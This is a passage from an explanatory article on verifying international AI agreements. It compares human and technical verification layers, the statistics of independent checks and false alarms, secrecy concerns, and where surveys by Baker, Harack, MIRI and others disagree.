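These measures address the problem of communication better than the problem of loyalty. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether the measures would work against a government that divided the work into small pieces and vetted everyone involved. The measures also depend on the state's consent.

Interviews can catch people who don't want to report anything. Employees who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other on the details, especially if the verifier questions them separately. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

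### Spies

Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages and break into computers without the verified party's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Countries without strong agencies could rely to some extent on the great powers, since the United States and China have every reason to watch each other.

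An intelligence agency's evidence is hard for anyone else to check, and publishing it may expose the source. A rival government can dismiss it as an invention. The better an AI company protects its models from theft, the harder it also becomes for spies to look for violations there.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these human sources with the technical ones from earlier sections in a scheme of six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle, on its own, confirm declared work, check that it follows the rules, account for all computing at known sites and find hidden sites.

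| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign traces of their own work | Owners or suppliers may compromise the chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | Unsolved analysis problems; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar quantities, to test whether declared work adds up | Unsolved analysis problems; the verifier needs its own trusted computers |
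| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations deliberately | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Staff reveal violations by accident | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence without permission | Hostile, and hard for others to check |

Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified in these layers, but the problems remain unsolved, so they expect cheats to get round the first three layers for now. Installation would also take time. Checking with small margins of error might take a sensor or tap for every chip, and Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but nobody knows how much assurance.

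Satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits are only supplements in this scheme, because a cheat can clearly get round them or they can't do any one of the jobs alone. They are still useful because getting round them creates new witnesses. A state that hides a data centre from satellites by building it in an unusual place has to hire some of the few firms that can build there, and their employees may talk.

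### What independence is worth

If two independent checks each miss 30% of violations, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Six such checks would together miss less than 0.1% (0.3^6).

The calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. Suppose 20% of violators are powerful enough to defeat every check, and each check independently misses 12.5% of the rest. One check then misses 30% of violators (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), two together miss about 21%, and six miss about 20%. Adding more checks cannot bring the figure below 20%, because the same violators defeat them all.

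Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems too strong for the human layers. If a government has frightened its staff or selected them carefully, the whistleblower programme and the interviews will probably fail together, and foreign agencies will find it harder to recruit insiders. The three technical layers differ more from each other, but all of them need secure devices and reliable analysis of what the chips did.

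Dependence between the technical and human layers can also help the verifier. Defeating a chip's security takes specialists, and one academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could approach many of them. The technical layers therefore strengthen the human layers by forcing a cheater to involve more people.

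Extra checks reinforce each other only where they cover the same violation. If a system catches 99% of forbidden training at declared sites but only 40% of hidden sites, a party that wants to cheat will build a hidden site. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of six checks wrongly flags 5% of honest parties, together they will flag about 26% of honest parties at least once (1 − 0.95^6). When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then running a focused investigation, and only later taking measures such as temporarily shutting down the suspect computers.

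### Secrets and the abuse of monitoring

Governments may refuse verification because they have legitimate secrets, and the openness that proves a state is complying may also make it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford. They regard it as the central political difficulty for some agreements, since armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

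One way to protect secrets is to limit what verifiers learn. The two sides could agree in advance which questions a verifier may ask, and employees could tell their own company if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. For models and code, Harack and colleagues also favour using a data centre that both sides have checked and that would release only the result. Locations are less sensitive than models, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

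The verifier could also misuse its power, for example by spying on dissidents or favouring its own companies. Baker and colleagues propose exempting small projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would reduce this danger.

### Where the main surveys disagree

Harack and colleagues find that many international agreements on AI could be verified without speculative advances in technology, and that rules for data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They also find that some activities will remain very hard to verify for technical and political reasons, above all the detailed behaviour of mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Research and policy work now, they conclude, can make later agreements cheaper and safer.

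The analysis makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that intelligence agencies and militaries use AI for sensitive work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. A plan that succeeds under these conditions should also succeed under easier ones.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
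|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The assumptions are pessimistic about the problem but more hopeful about the solution. The "yes" for data centres depends on the shared data centre and on simple verification hardware that somebody would have to design, install and defend against a state. Baker and colleagues list similar work among their unsolved problems and give no date for it.

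The two teams differ most over outside observation. Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence can show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but that states can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing. Baker and colleagues count intelligence as a full layer of verification that could help with every part of the job. A source inside a laboratory might reveal everything, but an agency can't guarantee that it will have one, so Harack and colleagues' view is the safer basis for a treaty. Wasil and colleagues fall in between, calling methods that need no permission a valuable starting point but expecting them to miss computing that is spread over many sites.

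Scher and Thiergart's survey, condensed in MIRI's *Summary*, puts more weight on inspectors. MIRI, the research institute where both worked on the survey, says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, though only with the host's permission. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so it has an interest in showing that verification is possible. It still repeats the survey's doubts about indirect methods such as measuring power use, and warns that watching large data centres gives cheats a reason to use many small ones.

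Baker and colleagues reply that tracking chips from the factory and talking to staff can still work when the sites are small. If a violator could train a model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, methods that rely on AI chips would fail, but the project would probably need many accomplices. They also concede that no system can enforce a fixed computing limit forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They think verification can instead ensure that governments understand the newest models early enough to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.
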